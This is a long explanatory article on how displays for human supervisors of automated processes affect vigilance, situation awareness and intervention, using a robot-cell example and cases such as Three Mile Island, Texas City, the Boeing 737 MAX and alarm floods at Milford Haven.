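# Displays for Human Supervisors of Automated Processes: Effects on Vigilance and Intervention

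## The operator, the display and the stop control

Displays for human supervisors of automated processes are the screens, panels and indicators that a person uses to follow a machine's work. Pilots, train controllers, ships' officers, anaesthetists and power-station control room staff all use them. In much of this work the machine is in control nearly all the time, and the person is there to step in on the rare occasions when someone has to. The designer of a display must decide how much information to show. More information may help the person understand what is happening, but reading it takes attention away from the machine, the track or the patient. Researchers have studied people who watch machines since the Second World War, but they have not settled how much a display should show.

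### A robot cell

In an industrial robot cell, for example, an arm inside a fence lifts hot castings off a conveyor, swings them round and sets them in a press once every twelve seconds. The operator, the person who supervises this process and can halt it, sits just outside the fence. A window gives the operator a direct view of the physical process, meaning the moving arm and the metal it handles. A screen next to the window shows the current program step, the arm's speed, the grip pressure and a list of messages. It shows only the part of the process that the sensors pick up, and the sensors can be wrong. The stop control, a red button within the operator's reach, halts the arm at once.

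Occasionally a casting starts to slip in the gripper. If the arm swings while the casting is loose, it will throw the casting at the fence, where a technician may be standing. At other times the arm hesitates and regrips the casting, which looks alarming from the window but is harmless. In either case the operator may or may not press the stop button, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Operator presses stop | Operator does not press |
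|---|---|---|
| Casting is slipping | Correct stop | Missed stop |
| Arm is only taking a fresh grip | Needless stop | Correct non-intervention |

How sure an operator should be before pressing the stop control depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A missed stop may injure someone, while a needless stop interrupts production and leaves castings cooling on the conveyor until the staff restart the cell. The arm makes 2,400 swings in an eight-hour shift, so an operator who halted one safe swing in a hundred would stop the line 24 times, which few plants would tolerate for long.

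After the casting slips, the operator has to notice that something has changed, understand what it means, decide to stop, and press the button. Any of these steps can fail. The operator may be reading the message list when the casting tilts, or may see the tilt and mistake it for a fresh grip. Another operator may understand the problem but hesitate because the shift manager complained about the last stop, or may have a hand too far from the button. These failures all look alike in the accident log, but the differences matter for the design of the screen because a richer screen could plausibly help operators understand a change but make them less likely to notice it.

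### Supervisory control and the out-of-the-loop problem

In the robot cell, a computer reads the sensors, works out the arm's next movement and makes it, while the operator monitors and occasionally intervenes instead of steering the arm. The engineer Thomas Sheridan described this change in 1970 as a shift from active to supervisory control. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review written with tank crews in mind, lists air traffic control, nuclear power and the monitoring of patients' vital signs among the jobs that now depend on sustained watching. In some forms of supervisory control, the machine carries out an instruction, reports back and waits for the next one. The robot cell, however, keeps running whether or not anyone is watching, so nothing in the work itself obliges the operator to look.

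People in this position can lose track of the process and then take over slowly or badly when it fails. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, describe such an operator as out of the loop. Someone who never moves the arm by hand gets little practice and few chances to learn how it behaves, which is one of the ironies of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. A reliable machine can also lead to automation complacency, which means checking the automation too little because it has always worked. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) call it a conundrum that the more reliable and robust the automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively. If a cell drops a casting only once every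 three years, its operator may never have pressed the stop button during a real failure.

### Situation awareness

The out-of-the-loop operator lacks situation awareness. Mica Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) gave the account of it that most researchers still use. The term informally means "knowing what is going on", and Endsley's formal definition has three levels: perceiving what matters in one's surroundings, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen in the near future. In the example of the slipping casting, an operator with all three sees that the casting hangs at an angle, understands that the gripper is losing it, and foresees that it will fly off during the swing. An operator who reaches only the first level sees the fault but may still fail to stop the machine in time.

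Endsley treats attention and working memory as critical limits on situation awareness. Both sides in the argument over displays can therefore appeal to her theory, because operators cannot comprehend a fault that the display never shows and cannot take in every item on an overcrowded screen.

Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of fourteen earlier reviews, quote one critic who thought the concept "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". Others object that its three levels divide a continuous cycle in which people's expectations guide where they look, and what they see changes those expectations. For the robot cell, it matters more whether operators with better awareness perform better.

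People with greater situation awareness tend to perform better, but the association is weaker than Endsley once reported. Her published synthesis implied an average correlation of about 0.46. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, re-examined 38 of the papers behind it and showed that she had averaged only the significant or nearly significant results. When they included all 241 reported correlations, the average dropped to 0.29. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), also reports a moderate positive association. A correlation of 0.29 leaves more than nine-tenths of the variation in performance unexplained. A new display might therefore raise awareness without increasing the number of correct stops, and an experiment that measures only awareness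 cannot rule this out.

### Asking operators what they know

Researchers have to infer an operator's awareness. The best-known objective method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. Experimenters pause a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, hide the displays and ask questions, such as whether the casting is level, whether the grip pressure is rising or falling, and where the arm will be in five seconds. They then compare the answers with those of experts who know the full state of the simulation. The most common alternative is self-rating, usually with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, in which operators score their own awareness on a scale after the run. Self-rating is easy to administer and does not interrupt the simulation.

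The two methods often disagree. Moens and colleagues report that a few studies find a moderate correlation between them, but most find no significant one. The most likely reason is that self-ratings reflect how confident and how busy people felt. The outcome also affects the ratings, since an operator who finished the run without an accident tends to remember having kept track of the process, even if the accident was avoided mostly by luck. A more basic problem is that people cannot report what they failed to notice, so an operator who never saw the casting tilt has no reason to give a low score.

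*Skilled and Unaware*, by Hamilton, Mancuso and colleagues, separates measures of actual knowledge of the situation from measures of perceived knowledge. *Individual differences in higher-level cognitive abilities do not predict overconfidence* reports a simulated air traffic control task in which the researchers used the gap between the two as their index of overconfidence. More impulsive people were more overconfident, while working memory and control of attention made no significant difference. A fuller screen may make operators feel better informed, and a display trial that relies on self-ratings could count that feeling as a benefit even if they know no more.

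Freeze tests have the better record. In the evidence that Moens and colleagues collected, freeze tests detected an expected difference between experimental conditions in 85.5 percent of 152 studies, and in 94 percent of the 64 studies that ran the test as designed. An alternative method, which asks questions while the simulation keeps running, did so in 64 percent. Two studies in Endsley's (1995) *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* found that the freezes did not disturb the operator, but some later reviews disagree. The method is largely limited to simulators, because researchers cannot freeze a real robot arm in mid-swing, ask questions and then resume as if nothing had happened. Moens and colleagues still recommend it as the best method now available.

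### Mackworth's clock

Noticing is the first step in the chain, and the one psychologists have studied longest. In the Second World War, British aircrew flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to care, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to find out why (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*).

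His answer, published in 1948, came from a deliberately dull experiment. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer, like a clock hand, that moved around a plain white surface by one equal step each second. It skipped a step twelve times in twenty minutes, or once in every hundred movements, and participants had to report each skip. Some kept watch for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours separated by a half-hour rest.

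Detection dropped after the first thirty minutes and stayed low. The National Academies put the initial drop at about 10 percent, followed by a more gradual decline over the rest of the two hours. People who had taken the break returned to their initial detection rate. This decline in detecting rare signals as time on watch increases is called the vigilance decrement. Later researchers have found it in many tasks, and at least half of the eventual loss often occurs in the first fifteen minutes.

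Mackworth had some participants listen for a telephone while they watched the pointer. Waiting for the call made them perform worse overall, but their performance rose sharply when the call came an hour in with a message to try harder. Shalev regards the message as motivating. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, count the call as an interruption, like the rest break, and note that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

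Other participants had a second display board, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour, and were told to expect more signals then. This made no difference. It is an early example of extra information failing to help, though the information was crude and the danger invented. Later experiments with several displays had mixed results. In one that the National Academies cite, people watched three displays at once, and their performance began to decline from the first signal. In others, people watching between six and thirty-six sources showed little or no decline over several hours but missed many signals throughout.

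It is hard to say how much of this carries over to the robot cell. Skips were frequent by industrial standards, and people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, so a real operator might do worse than Mackworth's volunteers. On the other hand, a skip was over in an instant. Klein and Feltmate report that Donald Broadbent, another pioneer of attention research, concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view. The slip is visible through the window for a second or two, whereas a warning on the screen can stay lit until someone deals with it.

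### Seeing less, or asking for more evidence

Researchers use signal detection theory to work out what has changed in the watcher when the detection rate falls, because the rate alone doesn't show this. The theory began in the study of the senses, and Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) set it out for vigilance tasks in *Beyond detection rate*. In the robot cell, every swing of the arm gives the operator some evidence of danger. Slipping castings usually give more evidence than safe ones, but the amounts overlap, since a clumsy fresh grip can look worse than a slow slip. Sensitivity is how well the operator can tell slipping castings from safe ones, and the response criterion is how much evidence the operator wants before pressing the stop control.

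If an operator catches fewer slips in the third hour of a shift than in the first, the change in needless stops can help explain why. If they have become more frequent, the operator has probably become worse at telling danger from safety, but if they have become rarer, the operator may be able to tell them apart as well as before but want more evidence before stopping. This is not unreasonable after three hours of harmless swings, and the National Academies suggest that watchers in experiments do much the same as they learn how rare the signals are. A sharper picture of the gripper would help an operator who cannot tell the difference much more than one who can but is waiting for more evidence.

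Researchers have disagreed about the cause of the vigilance decrement since 1963, when Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed it to a stricter criterion and Jane Mackworth and a colleague, using a different clock task, attributed it to a loss of sensitivity. In 1995 a meta-analysis found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions. Critics replied that people in such tasks make very few false alarms to begin with, so a stricter criterion has almost none left to remove and shows up in the statistics as a loss of sensitivity.

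Klein and Feltmate add the possibility of lapses, in which the watcher looks away or daydreams and for a while responds to nothing. They accept that some of the measured loss of sensitivity is an artifact but think it wrong to dismiss all of it. Hemmerich and colleagues observe that recent analyses support the stricter criterion and lapses more consistently than a loss of sensitivity. A plant would struggle to distinguish these explanations using its own records, because real slips are so rare that a pattern might take years to appear.

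### Three positions

Researchers and designers disagree about how to help the operator at the window. Some argue that operators fail because they cannot see what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next, so the display should show them this information, a policy known as automation transparency. Others would show less, because each added item competes with the physical process for the operator's gaze and may hold it while the casting slips, a problem known as attention capture. A third group would change the operator's job, because they believe no display can make a person reliably watch a machine that almost never fails.

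## The case for showing the operator more

An operator has to understand that something has gone wrong before they can stop a process in time. Advocates of fuller displays start from this point. They attribute most failures of supervision to poor feedback, meaning that the operator gets too little information about what the machine is doing, and they think designers can fix the feedback without removing the automation.

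### The autopilot and the first officer

Norman (1989) argued this from aviation accidents in *The "Problem" of Automation*. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. This would have swung the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. By then the crew had no time to work out the cause. The plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control, and was severely damaged.

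Norman asks what would have happened if the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The two arrangements are much alike for the captain, who is not flying in either. But a first officer who had to correct more and more would probably have mentioned it, and the captain would have started looking for a reason. The autopilot made the same corrections without alerting the crew, and Norman blames this lack of feedback for putting them out of the loop.

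In another of his cases, which a captain reported in 1987, the flight engineer did speak up. He mentioned that he was feeding all three of the airliner's engines from one fuel tank, but the level in a different tank was falling and he did not know why. The captain sent him to look at the wing through a cabin window. Meanwhile, the captain noticed that the control wheel had turned to the right because the autopilot was holding the aircraft level against a growing imbalance. The engineer came back and reported fuel swirling off the wing.

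Norman also describes a 1979 crash that did not involve automation. The captain of a commuter aircraft became incapacitated, and may have died, while landing on Cape Cod. He rarely answered his first officer's callouts even when he was well, so the first officer did not realise that anything was wrong. When United Airlines had captains feign a subtle incapacity in a simulator, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. Norman takes this as evidence that the problem is silence, not automation. It shows that a silent human partner is dangerous too, but it does not rule out automation as part of the problem, because autopilots of that period were silent far more often than captains were.

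Norman acknowledges a difficulty in the argument, which is that the crews already had the information. An autopilot of this kind turns the control wheel, and anyone on the flight deck could have seen it move. While writing the paper, Norman took part in an informal rerun of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, and the flight engineer missed the turned wheel even though he had read the accident report. He might have missed another dial too. Norman wanted something closer to the way a good crew talks, and he admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it. Existing attempts either left out too much or irritated people with constant comments. A programmer could easily write a warning for fuel leaving the wrong tank, but the next fault would involve some other system.

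In a later essay on automated cars, Norman summarised the same paper as a warning about automation complacency. People who would rather change the operator's job than the display could cite that warning just as well.

*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) turned the complaint about silence into two requirements. The first, observability, means that operators can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next, in relation to the state of the process. The second, directability, means that they can redirect the machine smoothly when they see a need to step in. A stop control gives the operator of the robot cell only the crudest form of directability. An operator who could slow the arm or make it set the casting down would have less reason to hesitate over a doubtful case, because a mistaken intervention would be less disruptive.

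### The light at Three Mile Island

The autopilot's crew could still look at the wheel or out at the wing. Norman quotes a description of a modern paper mill whose operators used to walk the floor, where they could smell, hear and feel the process, but now sit above it in a soundproof glass room. The display is nearly their only source of information there, so an omission from it does more harm than it would in the cockpit.

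The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania became the standard example. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve opened to let off pressure from the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean the valve had shut. The presidential commission that investigated the accident explained that the light showed only whether the valve was receiving the power that opened it, and that power had gone off as it should have. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. Another instrument misled the operators into thinking the system was too full, so they cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted.

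No instrument on the panel showed how much water covered the core. There were indirect clues, such as a high temperature in the pipe below the valve, but the valve had been leaking for some time and the operators expected that pipe to be hot. A light wired to the valve's actual position would have corrected one false belief at a critical moment, though the crew might not have noticed it while dealing with so many alarms.

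### Displaying the physics of the process

After the accident, many designers listed possible failures and worked out what information an operator would need to diagnose each one. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, pointed out that this method cannot help with a failure missing from the list. Rasmussen's laboratory at Risø in Denmark had reviewed 29 serious cases from the nuclear industry and 100 accidents in air transport, and found that operators made their worst errors in situations designers had not foreseen. In routine work, skilled people could often make up for a poor display.

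Their alternative, ecological interface design, starts from the process rather than from the list of failures. While a plant is working properly, its measurements stand in fixed relations to one another because of the laws of physics and the way engineers built it. Vicente and Rasmussen call these relations constraints. A fault changes the plant, so at least one constraint stops holding. To detect the fault, the operator needs to see every variable in the broken constraint. Since nobody knows in advance which constraint will break, the display has to cover all those that matter to the plant's goals.

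The simplest constraint to work through is a mass balance. For a water tank, it can be written as

rate of change of volume = flow in − flow out.

Suppose the tank has a floor area of two square metres, and water enters and leaves at 10 litres per second, so the level is steady. Then a valve downstream half closes and the outflow drops to 6 litres per second. The tank should now gain 4 litres per second, raising the level by 2 millimetres a second, or 12 centimetres a minute. If the level gauge does not move, the tank is leaking, the gauge has stuck, or one of the flow meters is reading wrongly. An operator who can see only the gauge sees a steady level and has no reason to suspect a fault.

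An operator with all three readings could subtract the outflow from the inflow, but probably would not do it every minute of a shift. An ecological display makes the difference visible. The designer might draw the inflow as a bar across the top of the tank and the outflow as a bar across the bottom, and join the ends of the bars with a line. The line is vertical when the flows match and slants when they differ. If the line slants but the level is not moving, the balance no longer holds. One balance cannot show which fault is responsible, so the operator has to compare it with the balances for neighbouring tanks and pipes. Vicente built an experimental interface of this sort for a simulated heating plant called DURESS. *What does an ecological interface look like* (2018) describes the interface as organised around balances of mass and energy.

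Drawing the relation also suits how people take in information. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an old experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which some people judged an object's size by eye and others calculated it. More of those who calculated got the exact answer, but their answers varied more than ten times as widely because some were badly wrong. Judgements by eye were seldom perfect but nearly always close. The result favours a picture for experienced operators who see the same plant every day, though Vicente and Rasmussen warn against assuming that perception always beats calculation.

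A display that covers every constraint could be crowded, so Vicente and Rasmussen organize the information in a hierarchy. For a plant, the hierarchy runs from its purpose, through its flows of mass and energy and functions such as heating and cooling, down to individual pumps and valves and their locations. The operator can watch the upper levels, which hold less detail, and go down only into the part that is out of balance. Similarly, someone repairing a television who finds that the power supply is at fault ignores every component unrelated to it. Vicente and Rasmussen concede that making information available does not guarantee that anyone will attend to it or interpret it correctly.

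### The tower at Texas City

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 fits the tank example well. Operators restarting a distillation tower pumped liquid into it for more than three hours without taking any out. The tower was 170 feet tall, but its level gauge covered only the bottom few feet. Once the liquid rose above that range, the gauge wrongly showed the level slowly falling. The tower overflowed, and the escaping liquid formed a cloud of vapour that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

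The US Chemical Safety Board found that the control system showed the flow into the tower and the flow out of it on different screens, and did not calculate how much liquid the tower held. Liquid was going in and none was coming out, so the level had to be rising, but the level reading was falling. A display that put the two flows and the level reading together would have exposed the contradiction without any new sensors.

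A better screen might still have failed. The board found that a separate high-level alarm had not worked, and that the operator at the control panel had worked twelve-hour shifts for about a month without a day off. He was also handling other units. Tired and overloaded, he could have overlooked a leaning line on a screen, just as the flight engineer in Norman's simulator overlooked the wheel.

### Licensed operators in a simulator

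By the mid-2000s, ecological displays had done well in many laboratory studies and in one realistic simulator test with professional petrochemical operators, but the comparable work on power stations had relied on university students. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, therefore recruited six licensed crews from a working boiling water reactor and tested them at a research project in Halden, Norway, in a full-scope simulator of the same plant. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern the six turbine operators.

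The researchers compared three displays. The traditional display reproduced the plant's original wall panels on a computer. The advanced display kept the same diagrams and added small trend graphs and some composite graphics. The ecological display included graphics of the balances. For the condenser, which uses seawater to turn spent steam back into water, it showed the heat lost by the steam beside the heat gained by the seawater. All three displays had the same alarms.

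Each operator worked through six scenarios after about seven hours of training. Plant procedures covered the faults in three scenarios but offered no solution in the other three. In each scenario, the operator monitored the plant for five to ten minutes before the first alarm, then spent 30 to 40 minutes dealing with the problem. An expert watched and scored the operator against solutions that experts had written beforehand.

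The ecological displays helped in one of the four combinations of scenario and phase. Their users did markedly better than users of either other display before the first alarm in scenarios that the procedures did not cover. After the alarm in those scenarios, the advantage disappeared, although the theory had predicted that it would be largest in that kind of problem solving. When a procedure existed, the choice of display made little difference before or after the alarm. Averaged over all scenarios and phases, the choice of display had no significant effect (p = 0.41). The interaction between display, scenario and phase was significant (F(2, 9) = 6.08, p = 0.02) and accounted for 12 percent of the variation in scores.

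The pattern makes sense. Operators with a procedure can follow it from any display that shows the readings it mentions, and once an alarm sounds they know something is wrong. Before the alarm, in a situation nobody planned for, they have only the physics to reason from. Burns, Jamieson and colleagues, who reported the programme's situation awareness results, likewise found an advantage in scenarios the plant's designers had not planned for and none where procedures were available.

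The result is fragile, though. Each operator used each display once with a procedure and once without, so the favourable finding is based on six runs per display. The expert scored the runs live and could presumably see which display was in use. Lau and colleagues also adjusted the scores for workload, using a questionnaire that included questions about whether the displays had been ambiguous or had left out information. A better display should change those answers, so the adjustment may have removed part of the effect it was meant to isolate, or distorted it in some other way.

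*Exploring Effects of Information Filtering With a VR Interface for Multi-Robot Supervision* cites a second nuclear design, an ecological interface by Anokhin and colleagues that reduced errors, reaction time and the load on operators. The Halden study is encouraging for someone with a stop control mainly because the benefit came before any alarm. But the crews had minutes to work out what was happening in a plant they could not see, while the robot cell's operator has only a second or two and can see the cell through a window.

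### Seeing into the automation

A mass balance shows what is happening in the tank, but not what the controller is about to do with the valves. Automation transparency deals with the latter. The word "transparency" causes confusion because engineers use it in two opposite senses, as van de Merwe and colleagues explain. For people who build remote-controlled robots, users see through a transparent system: it responds so quickly and naturally that they forget the machine and seem to handle the distant object directly. In research on supervision, transparency means that users can see into the automation and how it works. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, would prefer to call this second sense "apparency".

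The Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency model is the most widely used scheme for deciding what to show the operator. Chen and colleagues developed it for military work with robots and software agents. Its three levels apply Endsley's levels of situation awareness to the machine. Van de Merwe and colleagues illustrate them with a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers, and the same scheme fits the robot cell.

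| Level | What the display shows | Squad robot | Robot cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state and actions | The resources it has left | Arm carrying casting to press, grip pressure falling |
| 2 | Reasons | Its priorities in following the squad | Arm slowing because grip pressure is low |
| 3 | Projection, often with its uncertainty | How its resources will change | Press in three seconds, casting may not hold |

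An operator who saw the arm slow down would otherwise have to guess whether it was taking a fresh grip or losing the casting. The reason given at level 2 could tell the operator which it was and prevent a needless stop, while the projection at level 3 could prompt a correct one. However, the operator has very little time to read three lines of text. Designers also disagree about which information belongs at which level, and Skraaning and colleagues judge the experimental support for the model to be weak and inconsistent.

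### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known failure of hidden automation involved the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing designed the aircraft to fly like earlier 737s, but its larger engines, mounted further forward and higher on the wing, made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply and risk a stall. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. MCAS operated while the pilots were flying by hand, and nothing in the cockpit showed them that it was active.

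Skraaning and colleagues draw on the accident investigations and US congressional hearings to show that this was deliberate. Boeing left MCAS out of the crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. Its designers had considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure, but merged it with the indicator for a broader system. Minutes of one meeting record a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. In the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and the pilots fought a nose-down force they had no good means of understanding.

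Under the distinction above, Boeing built MCAS for pilots to see through. Skraaning and colleagues think that seeing into it would have helped the crews tremendously. That is plausible, but the accidents don't show how much a different display alone would have helped. Boeing let a single sensor trigger MCAS, and comparing several sensors might have prevented the false activation. By some accounts, Boeing told pilots about MCAS only after the first crash, so the Ethiopian crew could have known about it but still crashed.

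Skraaning and colleagues also do not want everything on display, because they expect that showing operators the inner workings of every automatic function would overload them. Electronic stability control in cars, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, saves thousands of lives a year even though drivers are not shown how it works. But drivers almost never have to take over from stability control, whereas Boeing's design relied on pilots to counteract MCAS if it went wrong. If designers count on someone as the backup for a function, that person needs to be able to see when it is acting.

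### When the display is wrong

A fuller display can also contain more errors, and a convincing error may be worse than a blank because it gives the operator a reason to stop looking. The usual reply, drawn from Three Mile Island, is that the display should show the valve's measured state rather than the command sent to it. A railway incident in Wales shows that this advice is sound but incomplete.

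Trains on the Cambrian lines run without lineside signals. A control centre at Machynlleth radios each train its permission to proceed and its speed limits, which appear on a screen in the cab. In October 2017 seven temporary speed restrictions were in force, all to give people at level crossings enough warning of an approaching train. According to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's report *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), the radio computer lost temporary speed restrictions whenever it restarted, ten to twelve times a year. A second computer then had to load them again.

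On the night of 19 October the radio computer restarted and the second computer failed to reload the restrictions. The signallers' screen showed all seven as loaded, each with a green flag. The signallers were instructed to compare the screen with a printed list before letting trains run, and the two matched. The software should have blocked the button that released the trains, but it activated it instead. Three trains passed over the line the next morning, and no driver reported a problem. The fourth went through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt, and the driver reported a fault with his display.

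The design specification distinguished commands from measurements. It required the radio computer to repeatedly send back the restrictions it held, and the screen to show these. But the same software both loaded the restrictions and read them back. When it failed, probably because of a corrupted database, both functions stopped, and the green flags on the screen kept showing the last good reading from before the restart.

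Sending the readings to the screen by a separate route from the one used for loading would have prevented the incident, according to RAIB, and so would monitoring the software that did both jobs. Showing the age of each reading would probably have helped too, because a flag that turned grey after a minute without fresh data could not have stayed green all night. Simon French, RAIB's chief inspector, concluded more generally that digital railways have to detect their own failures and report them to the people who need to know.

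There had been signs of trouble. Normally the flags vanished during a restart and came back one at a time as the computer confirmed each restriction, but that night they all came back at once, already green. An error message also appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody usually worked. The signallers had no instructions to watch the flags return, and neither their training nor the manual explained the message. As with the control wheel in Norman's fuel leak, the evidence was available, but in a form that nobody was likely to use.

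The signallers' check mattered because the computer that reloaded the restrictions met only the second of four levels of safety integrity, while the job required the fourth. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on the check to make up the difference. On a French high-speed line, it had instead kept the restrictions in memory that survives a restart, so nobody had to check them. The company told RAIB that it had not considered this change necessary in Wales because the signallers were checking the screen.

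## The case for showing the operator less

Most of the remedies for Three Mile Island, Texas City and the Cambrian lines add information to the screen, such as the valve's true position, a balance of flows or the age of each reading. Each addition makes sense on its own, but designers who would show operators less information worry about the total, because every item an operator checks takes time from the others.

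A full screen also makes changes harder to see. Psychologists have found that people often overlook large changes in a picture if the change happens during a blink or an eye movement, an effect they call change blindness. An operator who was watching the arm when a number changed will see only the new number when they look back, with nothing to mark it as new. They may remember the old value if the screen shows three numbers, but probably not if it shows forty. Operators can also overlook lights and flags that stay on all day. The signallers at Machynlleth saw green flags whenever things were normal, so another row of green flags gave them no reason to look more closely.

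### How many looks the operator can afford

Senders (1964) argued in *The Human Operator as a Monitor and Controller of Multidegree of Freedom* that people in real work divide their attention among many sources in turn, because their eyes can rest on only one place at a time. Earlier researchers had pictured the operator following a single signal continuously. Senders instead treated the operator as taking samples, and used a theorem from communications engineering to work out how many samples they need.

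A signal's bandwidth, W, is the fastest rate at which it fluctuates, in cycles per second. According to the theorem, about 2W evenly spaced samples a second are enough to reconstruct the whole signal. A needle that swings up and back at most once every ten seconds has a bandwidth of 0.1 cycles per second, so the operator needs to look at it about once every five seconds. An operator who looks less often could miss a swing.

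Each look also takes time, known as the dwell time, d. It is longer when the operator has to read a value precisely than when a rough impression will do. Multiplying looks per second by seconds per look gives the share of the operator's time that one source needs, and adding up the shares gives the visual load:

visual load = 2W₁d₁ + 2W₂d₂ + … + 2Wₙdₙ

If the load is above 1, the operator cannot keep up, however cleverly they arrange their looks.

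Suppose the operator of the robot cell needs to look at the arm once a second, for 0.4 seconds each time. The screen has four gauges, each of which needs a half-second look every five seconds. The plant's engineers then add three more gauges of the same kind.

| What the operator watches | Looks per second | Seconds per look | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, through the window | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
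| Four original gauges | 0.2 each | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Three added gauges | 0.2 each | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 1.1 |

Before the change, the operator had a fifth of their time to spare. Afterwards they are a tenth short and have to skimp on something. If they keep up with all seven gauges, they have 0.3 of their time left for the arm, enough for three looks every four seconds instead of four. If the looks are evenly spaced, the average delay before they see that a casting has started to slip rises from about 0.18 to 0.33 seconds. The added delay is modest, but the whole slip may last only a second.

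Text can be more dangerous than gauges even when it adds little to the load. A ten-word message takes about two and a half seconds to read, so one a minute adds only about 0.04 to the load, but a casting could slip and fly off while the operator is reading. A designer who checked only that the load stayed below 1 would miss this risk.

The model leaves out peripheral vision, which may be enough for the operator to notice an arm lurching. It also assumes that the sources are unrelated, but the flows into and out of a tank usually move together, so a look at one gives some idea of the other. An ecological display draws both flows and the level as one shape that the operator can take in at a glance. The operator's load depends on how many looks the display requires and how long they last, so a good graphic can add variables and still reduce the load.

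### A lively screen beside a quiet machine

Senders's sum shows how much looking a job needs, but not where people will actually look when they can't do all of it. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed a model for that in the early 2000s. They called it SEEV, after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. In its simplest form, with a weight on each term, it is

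attention to a place = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how strongly something stands out, for instance by flashing or moving. Effort is how hard it is to look at, which increases with the distance the eyes and head have to turn. Expectancy is how often the person expects to find something new there, and its role is much the same as that of bandwidth for Senders. Value is how much the information matters to the job.

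An ideal operator would decide where to look by expectancy and value alone, but real people also look at whatever flashes and neglect whatever is awkward to see. Researchers have used eye-tracking to test the model and set its weights, but an invented example with equal weights can show what it predicts for the robot cell. The arm scores low on salience because it repeats the same movement all day, and low on expectancy because it almost never drops anything.

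| | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, through the window | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Lively screen | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Quiet screen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the operator divides their looks in proportion to the totals, the arm gets 40 percent of them beside the busy screen and 67 percent beside the quiet one, even though it is the most important thing to watch in both cases. A reliable machine makes this worse, because each uneventful shift lowers the operator's expectation of seeing anything new through the window, while the numbers on the screen keep changing.

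The model also suggests a remedy, which is to save colour, movement and sound for what matters most, as alarms are supposed to do. Designers can't do much about how often the arm fails, but they can control salience.

### Alarm floods

An alarm signals when the operator needs to look, so in principle it removes the need for constant checking. But designers set the threshold low to avoid missing real faults, which produces false alarms. Suppose a sensor in the robot cell detects 99 percent of slipping castings and wrongly sounds for 1 percent of safe swings. In a shift of 2,400 swings, it gives 24 false alarms. If a casting slips once in ten shifts, the operator hears about 240 false alarms for every real one. A large plant may have thousands of alarms, and a single disturbance can trigger many of them.

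The explosion at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales became the standard example of an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than operators can handle them. On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire there and disrupted several units. A valve that should have let liquid out of one vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up, overflowed into the flare pipework and escaped. The explosion that followed injured 26 people and caused about £48 million of damage.

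*Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a five-hour barrage of alarms before the explosion. HSE's investigators found that the two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. If an alarm takes two seconds to read, one person reading them all would have had ten seconds of each minute left to work out what was wrong.

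The Milford Haven accident is evidence for better displays as well as for fewer alarms. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* criticises both the excessive number of alarms and the control panel graphics, which gave no overview of the process. It adds that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Removing alarms would have given the operators time to think, but it would not have corrected the false reading from the valve.

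Operators at an Esso plant also had to deal with at least three or four hundred alarms a day, according to an account quoted in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. Investigators of one incident there counted 8,500 alarms in a twelve-hour shift, or about twelve a minute. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering reports that rates of thousands a day are common in the industry.

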